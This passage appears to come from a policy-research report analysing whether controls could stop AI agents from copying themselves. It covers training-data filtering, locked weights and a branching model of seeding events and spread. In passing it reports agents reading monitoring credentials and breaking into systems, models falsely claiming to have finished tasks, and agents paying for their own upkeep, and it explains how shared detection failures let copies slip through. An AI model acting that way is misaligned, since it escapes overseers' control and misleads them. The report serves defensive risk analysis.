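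The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects and much worse on questions about biological threats. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with the earlier safeguards could. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms. This training took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, and someone who can do that can probably continue longer. The researchers think good training material may be harder to get. The set they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.

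The filtered models could still answer dangerous questions well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding another safeguard made it harder for the models to use such passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and access to the relevant text. The researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, which worked no better than filtering alone.

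Later studies suggest that filtering can be more precise and that its effect grows with model size. Researchers at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this lowered accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while preserving useful abilities.

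*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with around 1/30 when whole documents were removed. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

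However, someone who retrains the model doesn't have to repeat all that computation. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. At about a billion parameters, it needed 100,000 tokens if the developer had filtered whole documents and 230,000 if the developer had filtered individual tokens. Glarou and Jaggi then added training steps that pushed the model away from medical text while it was still learning everything else. This raised the figure to 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as much as with document filtering alone, but still only about 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model.

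These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, although the two studies aren't directly comparable. O'Brien and colleagues used larger models and tested whether they could answer specific questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well theirs predicted text. Medicine is also a much broader subject than biological threats, and a model can learn a lot about it from the biology that remains after filtering. If that explains part of the difference, filtering will protect less for broader subjects.

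Developers don't necessarily filter as carefully as these researchers do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, but postpones filters for specific harms until future models.

#### Separate modules and locked weights

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), the joint work that Amodei's statement cited, describes a method intended to confine dangerous knowledge to separate parts of a model that the developer can switch on or off. A developer could publish the weights without the dangerous modules and give vetted researchers controlled access to the complete model. This is a promising compromise because the public could still study most of the model.

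The method worked in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, where one model could replace several trained on differently filtered data. Anthropic has not used it in a production model. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to how well they would perform real tasks.

A developer could also encrypt the weights so that they run only on hardware with an authorised key. This would give the developer some control over copies, but nobody has demonstrated it for a frontier model. Researchers would also need permission to use the model, so it would be open in a much weaker sense.

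Websites that host models can check who downloads them and remove dangerous versions. According to the framework, the original terms of use don't reliably carry over when people upload modified versions. NTIA expects takedown requests to work better for large models, which tend to run in commercial data centres, than for small ones, which could run on household devices.

### Why filtering is a poor fit for self-copying

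O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. If a developer removes the few documents that contain facts about a particular virus, for example, the model can't easily work out those facts from the rest.

Self-copying draws on a much wider range of skills. An agent has to move a large file, install inference software, fix whatever goes wrong and start a program. These steps are mostly ordinary system administration, and in Palisade's tests Opus 4.6 and Opus 4 differed far more on them than on breaking in. The relevant knowledge is spread across manuals, programming forums and the code of many projects, and a model without it would be of little use to programmers.

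Anthropic recognises this limit in its account of the modular method, warning that some abilities may be "so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly". Removing a broad subject might also weaken the model in other ways. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that sufficiently large models benefit even from text that developers usually discard as poor. They studied the quality of text, not its danger, but their result suggests that discarding large amounts of useful technical writing would weaken a model.

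Even a successful filter might not stop an agent with internet access. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use the missing information when it was provided in their context. Installation instructions for AI models are easy to find online, so an agent that didn't know how to set up inference software could look it up.

A developer could limit something narrower, such as the model's knowledge of how to break into computers. This might reduce the number of machines an agent could enter, but it would also make the model less useful to defenders. It would not protect devices that require no password, like the imitation Android devices in Anthropic's experiment.

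It may be easier to influence whether a model tries to copy itself than whether it can. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models behaved better if their training data included more text that portrayed AI systems favourably. The effect lasted through the developer's later training, and most of it came from changes to the final 10% of the main training stage. The method did not require filtering the training data, so the model need not lose any skills.

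This probably wouldn't stop a criminal who deliberately retrains the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested models whose developers had filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and found that they weren't consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. But many unsupervised copies might come from people who never meant to make the model more dangerous, and a built-in tendency for the model not to copy itself could still help in those cases. Ordinary customisation would be the main threat to that tendency, since the framework reports that even training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Developers should therefore test for unprompted copying again after the kinds of further training that users commonly do.

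## What a feasibility analysis would have to measure

Nobody appears to have combined the evidence on these controls into one estimate of whether they could work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggested something similar, which was to try to quantify each promising control strategy's chance of success. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still called the assessment of loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

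### The steps of the analysis

1. Fix the aim and the time span. "No lasting population of unsupervised copies before 2030" is specific enough to estimate, while "preventing proliferation" isn't.
2. List the routes by which a first copy could appear, and who might be behind each.
3. Match each control to the routes it closes.
4. Estimate how much each control achieves against an opponent who reacts to it.
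5. Look for failures that would disable several controls at once.
6. Add up the costs, including the research that outsiders could no longer do.
7. Compare the result with what the same money and staff could achieve through preparation.

The answer can depend heavily on the time span. Protecting one developer's weights might prevent nearly every copy of a model that strong over six months, but it would matter much less over five years, because other developers would have published equally strong models long before then. The analyst would also have to count seeding events from models that nobody has trained yet.

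An analysis can better match controls to routes if it separates the number of seeding events in the period (n) from the reproduction number (R), which describes the spread after each event.

| Control | Open release | Theft or leak | Self-replication | Lowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security at the developer | No effect | Fewer thefts | Fewer escapes, if it also covers internal agents | n |
| Limits on release | Fewer or later releases | No effect | Fewer capable models for an agent to install | n and R |
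| Training a model not to copy itself | Works until somebody retrains the model | Works until somebody retrains the model | Fewer attempts | n and R |
| Hardware controls, network security and removal | Slower growth | Slower growth | Slower growth | R |

The controls in the bottom row work for every route, including published models, which security at the developer can't stop from spreading. But these controls have to work on machines all over the world, while security at the developer has to work in only a few companies.

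A control looks most effective before people react to it. Suppose theft would cause 60% of seeding events, and better security prevents every theft. If half of the would-be thieves use a published model instead, the number of seeding events falls by only 30%.

Without data on such reactions, the analyst has to ask experts. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American experts rated 11 categories of measures over three rounds in early 2025. They had little optimism that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical as the study went on. A feasibility analysis would need more specific answers, such as how many days a hosting company would take to remove a copy, so that somebody could later check which experts were right.

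Shared failures can matter more than the quality of any single control. Suppose a company has three ways to detect a copy, and each misses 10% of copies. If they fail independently, one copy in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three depend on the same login system, and an agent takes control of it 5% of the time, about 51 copies in 1,000 get past. The agents at OpenAI could read credentials for the company's monitoring tool, so a shared failure like this is plausible.

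Controls can also fail together even when each part works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a systems-safety method for finding dangerous interactions between people, software and organisations. Its case studies concern control systems with an AI component, not escaped AI agents, but the method suits this problem. In the Hugging Face break-in, one company had noticed the agents and another could switch them off. An analyst who checked each company separately might have missed the gap between noticing the agents and stopping them.

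### A model of whether copies take hold

A simple model, with invented values of n and R, shows how the two combine. Suppose each copy makes new copies at a constant rate and defenders remove copies at a constant rate. R is the copying rate divided by the removal rate. Let q be the chance that a single copy and all its descendants eventually die out.

Either defenders remove the copy before it reproduces, with probability 1/(1 + R), or it makes another copy first, with probability R/(1 + R). Removal ends the line. After copying there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability q². Therefore:

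q = 1/(1 + R) + R/(1 + R) × q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = 1/R. If R is 1 or less, the line is certain to die out. If R is above 1, the smaller solution applies, so one copy founds a lasting population with probability 1 − 1/R. For n independent seeding events, the chance that at least one founds a lasting population is:

1 − (1/R)ⁿ

| R | 1 seeding event | 3 seeding events | 10 seeding events |
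|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 42% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 70% | 98% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |

Controls at the source lower n, the number of seeding events, which moves the result left in this table. Hardware controls, network security and removal lower R, which moves it up. With R at 2, cutting seeding events from ten to five lowers the chance only from 99.9% to 97%, but cutting them to one lowers it to 50%. Security at the source therefore helps most when there are few other sources.

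An open-weight model would usually have many seeding events, because anyone who downloads it could launch a copy and lose track of it. With 500 seeding events, even an R of 1.01 gives a 99% chance of a lasting population. Lowering R from 2 to 1.01 would greatly slow the growth, but prevention would require an R of 1 or below.

The same model can estimate delay. If seeding events happen at random, s times a year on average, the average wait for one that founds a lasting population is:

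average wait in years = 1 ÷ (s × (1 − 1/R))

With two seeding events a year and R at 2, the wait is one year. Cutting seeding events to one every two years extends it to four years, and lowering R to 1.2 extends it to three. Doing both extends it to 12 years, which is a good reason to combine the two kinds of control if the aim is to gain time.

### Where the model breaks

The zeros in the table depend on R staying constant. Suppose R is 0.8, so a line that starts from one copy produces four more on average before it dies out. If each new copy has a 1% chance of finding a method that raises its R to 2, and half of the improved lines survive, each seeding event has about a 2% chance (4 × 0.01 × 0.5) of founding a lasting population. After 50 seeding events, the chance that at least one has done so is about 64%. Holding R just below 1 is therefore less safe than the model suggests, and defenders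 would do better to hold it far below 1, where lines produce too few copies to adapt much.

Shared weaknesses mean that seeding events aren't independent. If every copy runs the same model, a new detection method might catch them all, or a new flaw in common software might help them all. Suppose there is an 80% chance that R is 0.5 and a 20% chance that it is 2. An analyst who used the average, 0.8, would conclude that there is no risk of a lasting population, but with ten seeding events the chance is about 20%. An analyst should therefore calculate the chance for each plausible value of R and then average the results, instead of averaging R first.

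R can also change as the population grows. It may rise if copies share what they learn, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, or fall as copies run out of machines to enter. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, simulated a network of 100 machines in which a virus spread five times as fast as people removed it. The number of infected machines rose and then levelled off. A "lasting population" could likewise level off at a few hundred copies or a few million, and the formula does not predict which.

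### Lost research and spending on preparation

To estimate how much research a restriction would prevent, an analyst could list recent safety studies that used a model's weights and count how many would have been possible through structured access. The main self-copying experiments all used open-weight models, so a restriction that ended such experiments would also make it harder to estimate R and harder for a government to tell whether the restriction was still necessary.

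The comparison with preparation depends on where defenders start. In the earlier example, copies last ten days and R is 2. With ten seeding events, spending the budget to cut removal time to six days would lower R to 1.2 and the chance of a lasting population to 84%, not much better than the 97% from halving the number of seeding events. But cutting removal time to four days would lower R to 0.8 and, in the simple model, the chance to zero. An analyst who looked only at the first four days of improvement would undervalue faster removal.

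People might not remove copies from household devices for years, so defenders might never bring R down to near 1 by speeding up removal. Money might then be better spent on preventing seeding events or making devices harder to enter.

Preparation also helps against human intruders. The Singapore report gave societal resilience its own research area in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. The analyst should count these wider benefits, but also ask whether the preparation would happen, because a developer can improve its security this year while thousands of hosting companies and device makers may do nothing.

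### Which inputs researchers have measured

Without measurements, anyone forecasting the number of copies has to assume how fast they multiply. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario on the Alignment Forum, has the first self-replicating AI systems appear in mid-2026 and reach about 100,000 by November. Growing from one copy to that number in five months would require doubling every nine days. If copies lasted ten days on average, R would have to be about 1.8. Nobody appears to have reported a population near that size, which counts against the scenario's timing but doesn't show whether n or R was too high.

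| Input | Affects | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Memory a copy needs | R | Measured |
| Lag between closed and open-weight models | n | Measured on tests of ability |
| Time companies take to notice an intruder | R | Measured for people, but known for AI agents only from a few incidents |
| How long ordinary malware survives | R | Measured for some outbreaks |
| Success rate of one copying attempt | R | Favourable conditions only: weak targets at known addresses |
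| Time needed to make a copy | R | Favourable conditions only: suitable machines ready |
| Success of copies made by copies | R | Favourable conditions only: prepared targets |
| Improvement when agents share notes | Change in R | Favourable conditions only: devices the researchers supplied |
| Attempts nobody asked for | n and R | Mostly staged situations |
| Supply of reachable, poorly defended machines that can run a model | R | Not measured |
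| Survival of an AI copy on a stranger's machine | R | Not measured |
| Share of agents that can pay for their own computing | R | Not measured |
| Yearly number of thefts, leaks and escapes | n | Not measured |
| Speed at which copies adapt to defences | Change in R | Not measured |
| Research lost to each restriction | Cost | Not measured |

R is a product, so one very uncertain factor can make the whole estimate uncertain, even if the others are known precisely. Air and colleagues' success rates are uncertain by perhaps a factor of two, but the number of machines a copy could reach and enter may be uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Another hundred runs on the same weak targets would therefore hardly improve an estimate of R.

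The evidence on whether agents can pay for their own operation is mostly anecdotal. The Singapore report mentions projects in which agents have earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running, but a few examples don't show how many agents could do this or for how long.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar view of the evidence after grading 19 studies on how well each measured what it claimed to. It rated the evidence on autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies it assessed on the subject gave conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. The search for studies ended in August 2025, before Palisade's tests. But the paper found that no study of the eight properties it examined would generalise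 well to real conditions, and Palisade's tests have the same problem because their targets were weak.

### Methods to build on

#### Fault trees and safety cases

A fault tree traces an unwanted event back to everything that has to happen first. UK AISI used a modified version to identify the four abilities that RepliBench tests. If a model lacks one of them, that is evidence that it can't replicate on its own, but a model with all four may still be unable to.

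Evidence that a system is unable to do something can support a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer might argue that its model is safe to release because it can't keep a copy running. But a fault tree for an agent acting alone doesn't cover every route to unsupervised spread. Someone who steals the weights has already completed the branch for obtaining them, and a criminal can supply the money and pass the identity check. A safety case therefore needs a separate tree for each route and shouldn't rely on an inability that a human helper could make up for.

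A failed test also doesn't prove that a model can't do the task. UK AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks without doing anything, and refuse to continue once they noticed that they were in a simulation. To show that R is below 1, an analyst needs an upper bound on what a model might do, but the worst behaviour seen in testing is only a lower bound, as the Singapore report points out.

#### Estimates from engineering

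*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. The assessor traces the ways a system could cause harm, estimates each risk and combines the estimates in a report card. The workbook for this method would make controls easier to compare, because assessors have to write down assumptions they might otherwise leave unstated. However, a nuclear engineer can look up how often a type of valve has failed, while no such records exist for AI agents that copy themselves. Unlike valves, these agents might also look for ways around attempts to fix a problem.

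An analyst should also decide in advance which results would change the decision. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* does this with a yellow line for early warning and a red line at which development or release should stop. In July 2025 it placed most models below the yellow line for self-replication and some reasoning models above it. A government could set similar lines for R, such as a yellow line at an upper estimate of 0.5 and a red line at 1.

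#### Epidemic models of computer viruses

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM published an epidemic model of computer viruses in 1991, and most later models share its basic assumptions, according to the review *Computer Virus Propagation Models*. In their model, each infected machine has some chance each day of infecting another and some chance of being cleaned. A virus can therefore spread widely only if R, the average number of machines that each infected machine infects before it is cleaned, is above 1.

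IBM also collected data to compare with the theory, recording every virus incident among several hundred thousand office computers for six years. White and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of known viruses ever appeared in an incident on those computers. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to viruses spreading too slowly to sustain themselves. By analogy, most AI agents that can copy themselves in a laboratory might never establish themselves outside it.

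Even successful floppy-disk viruses took months or years to become common. People mostly exchanged disks within a small circle, so a virus often reached machines it had already infected. An AI agent on the internet has no such limit, so it could spread much faster. The review also found no model of malware that spreads in several ways at once, as a capable agent probably would.

White and colleagues found that antivirus software could be very effective inside one organisation, but that changes in computers and operating systems explained the main worldwide trends in viruses. The Brain virus, for example, declined after most people began starting their computers from hard disks instead of floppy disks. An analysis of how AI copies spread should therefore track changes nobody makes for security reasons, such as changes in the number of homes and offices with hardware that can run a model.

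### Studies that would supply the missing numbers

Trials against defended networks would give better estimates of success rates. Researchers could build an isolated network like a typical company's, with ordinary monitoring and a security team on duty, and have agents attempt the whole process. UK AISI lists testing the full process under realistic security as future work. If each copy of an agent can make 240 attempts before being removed, researchers would need about 720 attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that R is below 1. This is feasible, since Air and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments.

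To estimate how many machines are vulnerable, hosting companies and device makers could test samples of their own machines and publish only the totals. This would help analysts without giving attackers a list of targets.

Audits of weight security would help estimate n. An authorised team could try to remove a dummy file as large as the real weights, and the auditor could report which class of attacker would have succeeded. The Singapore report recommends arrangements in which evaluators can't read the weights and developers can't see exactly which tests the evaluators run. Developers should also report near misses, because a record without thefts is weak evidence of security. If five developers had no thefts in three years, each could still face a yearly theft risk of up to 18%, at 95% confidence.

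Takedown exercises would measure how long removal takes. Organisers could place a harmless program on the machines of companies that had agreed to take part, without telling their security teams when. The program would use the processor and network much as an AI agent does, but couldn't copy itself. The organisers could then time how long the companies took to notice it, find out who was responsible and remove every instance. RAND's tabletop exercise can't supply these times because nobody had to remove anything, though Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought present capabilities would be insufficient against the attack in the scenario.

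AI companies could run the same exercise on their own servers. METR (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small unauthorised group of agents, but couldn't have kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier groups to become much more plausible within months. It also assumed that the company was already trying to shut the agents down. At OpenAI in July, most of the delay came before any such effort began, so the exercise should start without warning.

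Some inputs will remain unmeasured, because nobody can responsibly release a self-copying agent to see how long it survives. Uuk and colleagues suggest that this may limit how realistic the evidence for the most dangerous abilities can be. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) avoids the problem by testing whether a risk score predicts failures in contained scenarios. This helps compare models, but it can't show that the score would predict a real escape.

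Analysts would have to get the rest from records of real incidents, like those IBM kept on computer viruses. In early 1992 news reports warned that the Michelangelo virus would wipe hundreds of thousands or even millions of computers on 6 March, but IBM's data indicated that the virus wasn't very common, and hardly anyone could find a verified case of damage on the day. A similar programme could monitor a fixed sample of servers and household devices for unsupervised AI agents. If it covered 300,000 machines and found none in a year, the yearly rate would probably be below one in 100,000 machines, provided the monitoring would have detected them.
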